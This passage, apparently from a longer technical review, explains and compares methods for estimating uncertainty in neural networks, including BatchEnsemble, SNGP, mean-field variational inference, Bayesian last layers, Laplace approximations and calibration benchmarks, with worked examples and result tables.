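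Fortuin and colleagues added a third ingredient, random noise on the logits whose size and correlations depend on the input. It represents doubtful labels, such as those for dog breeds that people confuse. In their ImageNet ensembles of four networks, adding the GP layer to a model that already included this noise raised the ECE on clean images from 0.015 to 0.028 and left the log loss about the same (0.790 and 0.798). On corrupted images, it lowered the log loss from 2.93 to 2.75 and the ECE from 0.048 to 0.044. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the pattern fits a layer designed for inputs far from the training data.

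### A cheaper ensemble on a pretrained model

A deep ensemble of large models is expensive. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, used BatchEnsemble instead, in which the members share most of their weights. Member i multiplies a shared matrix W₀, entry by entry, by the product of two vectors of its own:

Wᵢ = W₀ ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

In BatchEnsemble, the members share the million weights of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, and each adds only 2,000 of its own. The method has no explicit posterior, so it is a substitute for random weights only in the loose sense that a deep ensemble is.

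The language version of Plex fine-tunes T5, a pretrained text model, with BatchEnsemble in its later layers and SNGP's GP layer on top. The largest version has about 880 million weights. It omits spectral normalisation, on the grounds that the pretrained model already represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways. Its ECE was roughly three percentage points lower than the unmodified model's on both familiar and shifted data.

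BatchEnsemble was responsible for much of the overall gain. In a ranking over 54 measures, the two strongest methods were BatchEnsemble with the GP layer and BatchEnsemble without it. The GP version was slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at recognising users' requests, and both versions beat a full deep ensemble on these tasks. Monte Carlo dropout was best at flagging toxic comments.

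The image version of Plex uses the label-noise layer instead of a GP. In a test of large Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-100, the rate of detecting CIFAR-10 images was 92.9% with an ordinary output layer, 92.7% with a GP layer, and 95.4% with BatchEnsemble and the label-noise layer. SNGP reached only 79.8% on the same task with a Wide ResNet trained from scratch, so switching to a large pretrained network improved detection far more than changing the output layer did.

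### A recent combination

Newer work often starts from this combination. *AKD-BNN* (He, Liu and Liu, 2025) uses it to outline tumours and organs in medical scans. The GP supplies a prior over the network's predictions, and a small network adjusts the kernel's length scale and variance to each part of the image, so the model can treat a blurred tumour edge differently from the uniform tissue around it.

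On brain scans, U-Net, a standard network for segmenting medical images, had a Dice score of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.15. The Dice score is 1 when the predicted and true outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. An earlier Bayesian network with a fixed GP kernel had a Dice score of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.10, and the new model had 0.95 and 0.08. Half of the drop in ECE from 0.10 to 0.08 came from the adjustable kernel, and the other half came from features at several scales and a loss that gives more weight to uncertain regions.

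Only the larger drop, from 0.15 to 0.10, is relevant to combining the two methods, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from each. The earlier model differs from U-Net in its random weights, its GP and the way it enlarges its feature maps. He and colleagues started from that earlier model and added their own components one after another, but they never tested the random weights or the GP without the other.

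## What is lost when the posterior is simplified?

Researchers can compute an exact posterior for a linear regression with a few thousand weights, but for a deep network with millions of weights they have to simplify it. One way is to keep every weight random and ignore the correlations between them, as Bayes by Backprop and IVON do. This can distort the uncertainty of the whole network. Another way is to make only a few weights random, usually those of the output layer, and keep their correlations. This leaves out the uncertainty about the other weights.

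### Uncertainty between two clusters

A network with one input and a single hidden ReLU unit, w × max(0, x − c), can fit two training examples in many ways. If the targets are 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, it fits both exactly whenever c lies between −1 and 1 and w = 1/(1 − c). Its graph is flat up to c, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. With c = −0.5 and w = 0.67, the prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.67. With c = 0.5 and w = 2, it is 0. The graphs for different values of c agree at the two examples and differ between them, which is the uncertainty one would want.

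A mean-field posterior draws c and w independently, so it can also pair c = −0.5 with w = 2, which predicts 3 at x = 1 instead of 1. Keeping uncertainty low at the examples requires holding both weights nearly fixed, which also narrows the spread of predictions away from the examples. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) makes this argument with two hidden units.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned it into a theorem about regression networks with one hidden ReLU layer and independent Gaussian weights. Let p and q be two inputs on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and let r lie between them, closer to the origin than either. Then

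Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both −1 and 1, it can't exceed 0.14 anywhere between them. The theorem also covers lines that cross a plane at a right angle, if one input is zero everywhere on that plane. It holds for every choice of means and variances, so a better optimiser or prior can't remove this limit.

Part of the proof is short. Once the first layer's weights are fixed, the output variance is a sum over hidden units, plus a constant for the bias:

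Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) × max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

where aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i. Each term is a convex function of x, so its value at an intermediate point can't exceed the larger of its values at the ends. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and break this pattern. The randomness of the first layer adds a second part that isn't convex but obeys a looser bound. In Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs alone, the first layer is fixed and only the convex part remains, so the standard deviation between the two examples can't exceed 0.1.

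Foong and colleagues compared the methods on two clusters of points. HMC and the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave about the same uncertainty in both places. The approximation, not the Bayesian model, therefore caused the overconfidence between the clusters.

They also measured the practical cost, using 11,934 records from a ship's propulsion system. Each model started with five labelled records and then chose 50 more, one at a time, always taking the record about which it was least certain. The table gives the typical test error in standard deviations of the target:

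| Model | One hidden layer, chosen | One hidden layer, random | Four hidden layers, chosen | Four hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width GP | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing records by the mean-field network's uncertainty worked much worse than choosing them at random. This method kept selecting records at the edges of the data and skipped whole clusters near the middle.

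### Does depth repair it?

The theorem does not hold for networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough mean-field network of this kind can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as desired. Their construction keeps the lower weights almost fixed and uses two units in the second hidden layer. One unit computes the desired mean, and the other computes the desired standard deviation, which the network multiplies by an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

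Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) give a more general reason for optimism in *Liberty or Depth*. Multiplying independent weights produces correlated results. Suppose a network without non-linearities multiplies two inputs by 1 and then multiplies their sum by a random weight a. The output's slope with respect to each input is a, so the two slopes are perfectly correlated even though the network has no correlated weights. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any two entries in a product of three independent random matrices can be correlated. They extended part of this result to networks with non-linearities.

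Neither proof shows that training will find such a posterior. In tests by Foong and colleagues, deeper mean-field networks were still often about ten times too confident between the two clusters. Even when training started from a posterior with the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least part of the cause. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* shows a three-layer mean-field network that did become less certain between clusters, so training can succeed, but not reliably.

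Farquhar and colleagues tested how much is lost in real posteriors when the weights are treated as independent. They ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted two Gaussians to the samples around one peak, one with all correlations between weights and one with none. The Gaussian without correlations was much worse in shallow networks, but the difference almost disappeared as depth increased.

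For large networks, they cite ImageNet results from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent visits late in training:

| Network | Correlations | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | None | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | Some | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | None | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | Some | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

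Dropping the correlations at least doubled the ECE and raised the log loss in both networks, so Farquhar and colleagues' reading of these figures as similar is fair only for accuracy. They point out that variational inference, unlike SWAG, searches for a peak where the weights are nearly independent, so a variational method might lose less.

### Very wide networks

Greater width can make mean-field inference worse. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) studied networks with odd activation functions, such as tanh, for which φ(−a) = −φ(a). They proved that, for a fixed regression dataset, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the network becomes infinitely wide, while the exact posterior's predictions do not.

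The cause is the KL term. With M hidden units in one layer, the mean prediction is

(1/√M) Σᵢ E[wᵢ] E[φ(aᵢ)]

because independence lets the average of each product split into two averages. Under the prior, both are zero. To move the prediction, the posterior has to shift the means in both layers, and the KL charges for every shift. Reaching a given prediction requires a KL that grows at least in proportion to √M, so a network 100 times wider pays about ten times as much. The possible improvement in fit is limited, and beyond some width it is no longer worth the price.

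With two training points, at targets −1 and 1, networks more than about 1,000 units wide had mean predictions within about 0.01 of zero, the prior mean. The theorem assumes an odd activation function, which ReLU is not, and Coker and colleagues built a dataset on which very wide ReLU networks do learn. On their other datasets, though, wider ReLU networks also fitted worse. The theorem doesn't contradict IVON's good results on ImageNet, because the argument for one hidden layer requires the width to be much larger than the square of the number of examples. Coker and colleagues also say that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary size.

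### Making only some weights random

If assuming independent weights loses too much and modelling all their correlations takes too much computation, a third option is to make fewer weights random. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) proved in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that a network needs only n random biases to represent essentially any continuous distribution over n outputs. Any random outcome can be written as a function of the input and some independent noise. The random biases supply the noise, and a wide enough network with fixed weights learns the function.

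This answers a question about what a network can represent, and it has little force for classification, where an ordinary network can already output any class probabilities. It also doesn't show that the spread will widen where data are missing. The experiments are more relevant. Sharma and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet by mean-field variational inference, with different parts random:

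| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

Making every weight random gave the worst result on both datasets. Randomising only the input layer gave almost exactly the ordinary network's scores, so it beat the fully random network mainly because it avoided the harm from randomising the other layers. Only the model in the last row clearly improves on the ordinary network, and only in log loss.

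The same pattern held with more accurate inference. On small regression problems, Sharma and colleagues used HMC to sample only the largest weights and held the rest fixed. Performance improved at first as they sampled more weights, then levelled off. When the test data came from a range missing from the training set, sampling more weights eventually made predictions worse.

They also re-examined the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released as a reference posterior. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, but for less than 60% under some corruptions. Resampling a single chain gave agreement above 94%, so the chains differed by more than sampling noise. The reference is therefore itself uncertain on corrupted images, which makes it harder to say what a partly random network has lost.

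### The Bayesian last layer

The most common simplification is to make only the output layer random, which guards against a form of overconfidence in ReLU networks. These networks are piecewise linear, so when an input is multiplied by an ever larger number δ, it eventually passes the last bend and its logit grows linearly with δ. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence then approaches 1 for almost every input. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because the logit still grows after it is divided by a constant.

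Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that Gaussian output weights are enough to keep confidence from approaching 1 far from the data in two-class problems. If the weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the input has features φ, the usual formula for averaging a sigmoid divides the mean logit μ·φ by √(1 + πφᵀΣφ/8). As the input is scaled far from the data, the mean logit and the square root both grow in proportion to the scaling factor, so their ratio approaches a constant that depends on how many standard deviations the mean logit is from zero. The limiting confidence is 0.83 at one standard deviation and 0.998 at four, so the theorem does not rule out high confidence far from the data. With an RBF kernel, the probability instead returns to one half far away in feature space.

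Kristiadi and colleagues computed Σ after ordinary training, using the same Laplace formula as SNGP but with the network's own features φ instead of random Fourier features, and I/s² instead of I, where s² is the prior variance of the weights. The method requires one pass through the data and inverting one matrix with a row and column for each feature. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, fitting took 23 seconds. Predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 100 to 151 for Laplace approximations over all layers.

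In a test with two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on noise images scaled up 100 times was 98.9% for the ordinary network, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with last-layer Laplace. The drop with Laplace came partly from s², which Kristiadi and colleagues tuned to give low confidence on noise. Average confidence on the real test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%, while accuracy stayed the same, so the classifier was probably underconfident on familiar images.

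The proof covers only two-class problems. With ten classes and noise scaled up 2,000 times, last-layer Laplace worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on MNIST, where its average confidence on the noise was 99.9%. In the same MNIST test, the average confidence of SV-DKL, the deep kernel with a GP output layer, was 58.6%.

### Training the last layer's distribution

Laplace's method adds uncertainty to a network that never took it into account during training. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train the two together without drawing samples. Their method, VBLL, gives the output weights of class k a Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance Sₖ. For an example with features φ and correct class c, the loss is

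log Σₖ exp(μₖ·φ + ½ φᵀSₖφ) − μ_c·φ

plus the example's share of the KL to the prior. (This leaves out an optional term for noise on the logits.) The formula uses the fact that the average of exp(z) over a Gaussian is exp(mean + variance/2). It averages inside the logarithm, where the exact ELBO averages the logarithm itself, so it overstates the loss.

With two classes whose logits have means of 2 and 0 and a variance of 1 each, the exact average log loss is about 0.24 if the first class is correct, while the VBLL formula gives 0.63. With zero variance, both give 0.13. The VBLL formula therefore penalises variance much more than the ELBO does, so training will probably shrink the variance further than exact optimisation would.

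For K classes and r features, the extra storage for a variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) grows as Kr² with full covariances and as Kr with diagonal ones. With 1,000 classes and 1,280 features, full covariances take about 1.6 billion numbers and diagonal ones about 1.3 million. Because the features train along with the last layer, VBLL could in principle overfit as flexible deep kernels do, but Harrison and colleagues report that mini-batch noise prevented this in practice.

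### Updating the last layer as a filter

A newer method updates the output weights with an exact formula for each mini-batch instead of by gradient descent. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, treat the best output weights as a moving target, as a radar operator treats an aircraft. Before each batch, the filter adds a small variance q to every weight to allow for movement. It then combines that prediction with the batch:

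Σ_new⁻¹ = (Σ_old + qI)⁻¹ + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

The simplified update replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each class, based on the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. All classes then share one covariance matrix, and a few rounds of matrix multiplication give the means.

The added variance, q, also stops the posterior from collapsing. Suppose a single weight starts with variance 1 and each batch adds 100 to its precision, the inverse of its variance. After 30,000 batches, the variance is about 0.0000003 with q = 0, but it levels off near 0.0001 with q = 0.000001. Adding variance departs from Bayes' rule when the features are frozen and the weights being estimated don't change. It is still useful because the filter passes over the same images many times and would otherwise count each repeat as independent data. With q, the filter gradually discounts the earlier passes.

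To make a prediction, the filter divides each class score by √(1 + q|φ|² + φᵀΣφ), a temperature that varies with the input, as in SNGP. Marković and colleagues tested the filter on frozen features from DINOv3, a family of pretrained image models, against VBLL and an ordinary output layer with temperature scaling. With the largest model, the filter had the best accuracy and log loss on all five tasks. On car photographs in 196 classes, it reached 92.9% accuracy and a log loss of 0.257, compared with 88.4% and 0.372 for temperature scaling and 88.2% and 0.388 for VBLL. VBLL never had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on these five tasks.

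Marković and colleagues note that the varying temperature can't explain the gain in accuracy, because it never changes the predicted class. The gain came from the better mean weights that the filter found. With the smallest DINOv3 model, the filter's log loss was worse than temperature scaling's on three of the five tasks, though nobody had retuned the methods for that model.

Detecting unfamiliar images is a more direct test of the variance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the filter wrongly accepted 0.8% of house-number images, compared with 2.6% for VBLL and 3.2% for temperature scaling. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the filter again detected house numbers best but had the worst log loss on CIFAR-100, 0.203 against 0.188 for temperature scaling.

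The filter also worked when the whole network was trained. On ImageNet, a network fine-tuned with the filter matched the ordinary network's final accuracy, log loss and Brier score in 8.7 hours instead of 17.4. It lost its advantage on sketches of the same objects, where its log loss was 1.33, worse than the 1.29 for temperature scaling and 1.25 for VBLL.

### Why a Laplace posterior over all layers can underfit

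All these last-layer methods treat the features as certain. A Laplace approximation over every weight avoids that, but networks sampled from it can fit the training data badly even when the trained network fits well. For example, suppose a network computes abx, the slope that best fits the data is 1, and training ends at a = b = 1. The data determine only the product ab, so a = 2 and b = 0.5 would fit equally well, and the settings that fit lie along a curve. The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian that stretches along the curve's tangent at a = b = 1, where raising a by some amount lowers b by the same amount. One plausible draw is a = 2 and b = 0, which predicts zero for every input.

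The usual remedy is to make predictions with a linearised network:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + g(x)·(w − ŵ)

where ŵ is the trained setting and g(x) the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. In the example, g(x) = (x, x), so a change of +1 in a and −1 in b cancels and the prediction stays at x.

Sampling from a projected posterior means drawing a random change to the weights and removing every component that would alter a training prediction in the linearised network. The variance at a new input x is the prior variance times the squared length of the part of the gradient g(x) that is orthogonal to every training gradient. If the only training gradient is (1, 0) and the prior variance is 1, an input with gradient (3, 0) has variance 0, and one with gradient (3, 4) has variance 16.

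This posterior can't underfit when predictions come from the linearised network. It still can in the original network, where a large step along the tangent can move away from the weights that give the same training predictions. The posterior also assigns zero variance to the prediction at every training input, as if the labels contained no errors or randomness. Sampling from it is computationally demanding because each output for each training example adds a constraint, for a total of 1.2 billion on ImageNet. Alternating projections make this manageable by enforcing the constraints of one mini-batch at a time and cycling through the data until the sample satisfies them all.

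### Restoring the earlier layers at last-layer cost

*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) approximates the full gradient g(x) while keeping inference in the last layer. The product g(x)·g(x′) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and a GP with this kernel accounts for small changes to every weight. Computing its exact posterior takes time proportional to N³ + N²p for N examples and p weights.

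The gradient for the output weights is just the feature vector φ. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use least squares on the training data to find the matrix A for which Aφ best predicts the rest of the gradient. For regression with noise variance τ², the variances of the standard last layer and of their method are

standard: φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ/τ² + I)⁻¹ φ
theirs: φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ/τ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹ φ

where the rows of Φ are the training features. Since AᵀA can't be negative in any direction, the second prior term is never larger than the first, and the variance is never smaller. With one feature equal to 1 and A = 3, the prior term falls from 1 to 0.1. If the data term is 4, the variance rises only from 0.20 to 0.24. If the data term is 0.1, it rises from 0.91 to 5. The correction matters most where data are scarce.

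With r features and N examples, computation time grows as r³ + Nr², the same as for a standard last layer. Using a random subset of k examples reduces this to r³ + kr², with an error that shrinks as 1/√k. The guarantee of a larger variance applies to the version without subsampling.

A larger variance is an improvement only if the old one was too small. The method also computes its variance from φ alone, so it can't repair feature collapse.

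On all five small regression datasets, the method had a lower test log loss than a standard Bayesian last layer. When predicting concrete strength, its loss was 3.10, compared with 3.39 for the standard layer, 3.19 for VBLL and 2.99 for Bayes by Backprop, which did best. The method was also tested on a decision task where the best choice is rewarding only in rare situations. In the hardest version, the cumulative loss from wrong choices, measured relative to random choice, fell from 55.8 to 21.8, compared with 24.4 for VBLL.

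They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the probability of ranking an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one:

| Method | Log loss | ECE | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard last layer | 0.58 | 0.046 | 88% | 62% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.57 | 0.044 | 84% | 55% |
| NTK features, subsampled | 0.56 | 0.029 | 91% | 65% |
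| SNGP | 0.89 | 0.027 | 85% | 52% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1.39 | 0.220 | 89% | 54% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.47 | 0.030 | 80% | 65% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.31 | 0.013 | 92% | 61% |

The NTK features improved on the standard last layer in every column. Monte Carlo dropout, despite its crude posterior, did better still in every column except the last. Dropout changes how the whole network trains, while the NTK method adds uncertainty to a network after it has been trained, so the large difference in log loss probably reflects better learned features as well as better uncertainty.

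## How well calibrated are these methods when tested side by side?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own method against competing methods they chose and tuned. The same method can therefore look good in one study and poor in another. For example, IVON's log loss was among the best in Shen and colleagues' tests but very poor in the pSMILE developers' tests. Benchmarks by outsiders remove some of this bias, but they rely on the same scores, each of which is incomplete.

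### What the scores miss

ECE depends on where the bin edges are. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.72, of which 82 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.78, of which 68 are correct. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.75 leaves a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy in each half, so the ECE is 0.10.

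The expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions with confidences near 0.8, and they fall into ten narrow bins of 100. By chance alone, the accuracy in a bin differs from the average confidence by about 0.03 on average, so the ECE is about 0.03 instead of zero. With 10,000 predictions, it is about 0.01. A difference of a few thousandths between two methods may therefore be noise.

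The usual ECE also ignores every class except the top one. It treats forecasts of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) the same, although a doctor would want to know whether the second diagnosis has a probability of 40% or 20%.

The log score needs no bins and uses the probability the model gave to the correct class. Many papers report it with the sign reversed, as the test log-likelihood. Like a calibration test, it uses only the averaged probability, so it can't show whether the spread around that average is right. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives examples in which the approximation with the higher test log-likelihood is further from the exact posterior, although many papers treat a high value as evidence of a good posterior.

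It also gives regression examples in which the model with the higher log-likelihood has larger errors. This can happen when the more accurate model understates its uncertainty. A forecast that misses by 1 with a stated standard deviation of 0.1 has a log-likelihood of −48.6, while one that misses by 2 with a standard deviation of 2 has a log-likelihood of −2.1.

A comparison can also be unfair if researchers apply temperature scaling to only some of the methods, a practice that *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) criticizes. A Bayesian method may beat an unscaled network only because it lowers overall confidence, which temperature scaling can do by fitting one constant, with very little computation. The tests of SNGP and SIKA-GP have this weakness.

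### Ranking images by uncertainty

The broadest recent comparison is a benchmark of 23 methods on two image tasks, which Hofman and colleagues published in November 2026 alongside their software package, probly. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned the same pretrained 50-layer ResNet with each method for 20 passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, they trained 18-layer ResNets from scratch. They took most settings from the papers that introduced the methods.

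In selective prediction, the model rejects the inputs with the highest total uncertainty. The score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over all rejection rates. In detection, the score is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher epistemic uncertainty than a familiar one. "Similar" below means photographs of objects that resemble the ImageNet classes but belong to none of them. "Different" means images further from the training set, such as close-ups of textures.

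| Method | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4% | 78.8% | 80.3% | 99.4% | 91.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% | 99.0% | 89.4% |
| Variational network | 93.0% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Laplace | 91.6% | 78.5% | 82.1% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
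| VBLL | 91.7% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 99.4% | 86.1% |
| SNGP | 89.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% | 99.1% | 88.4% |
| DDU | 92.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% | 99.7% | 92.8% |

DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) trains one network with spectral normalisation and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It treats an input as unfamiliar if the input's features have a low density under these Gaussians.

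The ordinary network is hard to beat at selective prediction. On ImageNet, only three methods in the table do better, and the largest gain is 0.8 percentage points. Even that gain may not come from better uncertainty estimates, because the score also rises with accuracy, and ensembles are usually more accurate even before any inputs are rejected.

These scores depend only on how a method ranks inputs, so they don't measure calibration. Temperature scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged, but its selective-prediction score on ImageNet is 1.3 points lower than the ordinary network's. This is presumably because the ranking uses entropy to measure uncertainty, and dividing the logits by a constant can change which of two inputs has the higher entropy. Dividing by the same constant improved detection on ImageNet, where the temperature-scaled network did better than dropout, the variational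 network, VBLL and SNGP.

Several methods rank differently on the two datasets. The variational network is better than the ordinary one at selective prediction on ImageNet but has the lowest score in the table on CIFAR-10. The prior is one likely reason. For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues centred a narrow prior on the pretrained weights, which kept the network close to a good solution, whereas the prior for CIFAR-10 was ten times as wide and centred on zero.

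SNGP does worse than the ordinary network in every column, whereas in the tests by Liu and colleagues it improved detection of house numbers by almost five points. The two studies use different architectures and measure uncertainty differently. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues also attached the GP layer to a network pretrained without it. Their result is better evidence of how SNGP performs with standard settings than of how well it can perform.

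How uncertainty is summarised can matter as much as the method. On one collection of unfamiliar photographs, Laplace scored 87.0% and the deep ensemble 84.9% when Hofman and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy. With a measure based on squared differences between the sampled probabilities, the ensemble led by 78.7% to 75.8%, though Laplace's results varied between runs by nearly as much as that gap. The credal wrapper, another method in the benchmark, reuses the ensemble's ten trained networks and uses the range of probabilities they give each class. This raised detection on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 95.2% without further training.

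On one graphics processor, an ensemble took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet and a single network took about three. At prediction time, the ensemble needed ten passes through the network, while dropout and the variational network used 100 each. SNGP and VBLL needed one pass, followed by 100 samples at the output layer, which take little compute. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to anyone who needs one method for every task, and DDU when computing time is limited. The recommendation of DDU suits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet, where DDU detected similar objects almost ten points less often than the ordinary network.

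Gillis and Trappenberg advise comparing methods using equal amounts of compute, because much of an ensemble's apparent advantage comes from several times as much training. By that standard, an ensemble should also be compared with a single network that is larger or trained for longer.

### Choosing which examples to label

Epistemic uncertainty should be most useful in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people will label next, because it is the part of the model's uncertainty that more examples can reduce. Hofman and colleagues compared choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty with choosing them by total uncertainty, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

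They used CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, one with numerical descriptions of capital letters and one with synthetic data in five classes. On CIFAR-10, each run began with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds, with a new network trained every time. The scores are test accuracies averaged over all rounds:

| Method | Letters, epistemic | Letters, total | Synthetic, epistemic | Synthetic, total | CIFAR-10, epistemic | CIFAR-10, total |
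|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.2% | 96.3% | 65.5% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Variational network | 95.5% | 95.6% | 31.6% | 43.5% | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Laplace | 94.6% | 94.6% | 57.4% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 77.5% |
| VBLL | 93.4% | 94.7% | 81.8% | 77.9% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0% | 95.9% | 78.3% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Epistemic uncertainty was rarely a better guide than aleatoric uncertainty for choosing which points to label, and on the synthetic data it was usually much worse. VBLL was the one clear exception. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are quite informative. They add that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle of using it to choose points.

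An ordinary network did about as well as most of these methods when it used margin sampling, which picks the examples whose two most probable classes have the closest probabilities. It scored 95.9% on the letters, 89.0% on the synthetic data and 81.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.4%, 87.5% and 79.4% with randomly chosen examples. Hofman and colleagues write that no method beat margin sampling on the tabular data, but dropout did slightly better on the letters in their figures. On the synthetic data, every method in the table did worse than the ordinary network with randomly chosen examples.

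Some of these low scores probably reflect networks that trained badly. SNGP, which is not in the table, averaged only 29% on the letters. The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from its accuracy, since an ensemble trained on randomly chosen examples already matched the ordinary network trained on examples chosen by margin sampling.

### Checking against known probabilities

A stricter test compares a model's probability for one input with the true probability, which researchers can estimate by asking many people to label the same image. Hofman and colleagues did this with three sets of images: microscope pictures of mouse bone (about 15 labels each), MRI scans graded for quality, and computer-drawn shapes whose colour and outline blend from one class into another. On these images, they tested ensembles of ten networks but not the other methods in their benchmark.

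The ensemble's mean probabilities differed noticeably from the annotators' distribution. The total variation distance between them was 0.22 for the mouse bone, 0.17 for the scans and 0.20 for the shapes. For comparison, the distance would be 0.20 if annotators split 70 to 30 between two classes and the ensemble gave both classes equal probability.

The spread of the ten networks' predictions did worse. Hofman and colleagues checked whether, for every class, the share of annotators who chose it lay between the lowest and highest probabilities the networks gave it. This was true of 4% of the mouse-bone images, 27% of the scans and 30% of the shapes. The test is strict, and part of the failure may be harmless. When all the annotators agree, one class has a share of exactly 1, so the image counts as a miss even if all ten networks give that class a probability of 0.98. Fifteen labels also give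 only a rough estimate of the true probability. Even so, the range of the ten networks' predictions clearly can't be expected to contain the true probability.

Wider ranges can cover the truth more often but are less informative. Another method in the benchmark deliberately keeps networks that fit the training data less well. Its ranges covered the annotators' distribution for 83% of the scans, but they were 0.67 wide on average, compared with 0.13 for the ensemble. On the shapes, they covered only 8%.

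Synthetic data avoid the need for annotators. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated two-dimensional points from known densities, so they could calculate the true probability of each class at any point. In one of their two main datasets, a point at distance r from the centre has odds of 8 exp(−r/4) to 1 of belonging to the first class. Its probability of belonging to that class is 0.89 at the centre, 0.5 at a distance of 8.3 and 0.05 at a distance of 20.

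Six classifiers were trained on between 250 and 10,000 points. Four were neural: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. The other two were Gaussian-process (GP) classification and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of the data in each class. The GP used the two raw measurements with no network underneath, so it tests the idea behind a GP output layer without learned features.

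All six methods gave probabilities close to the true ones where training points were plentiful, and more data brought them closer. The ranking changed with the dataset, and the GP scored better than many of the others on one and worse on the other. Average uncertainty on the test set fell or stayed level as the data grew, except with evidential deep learning, where it rose. For every method, the spread was roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it was largest for probabilities near one half and added little information beyond the probability itself.

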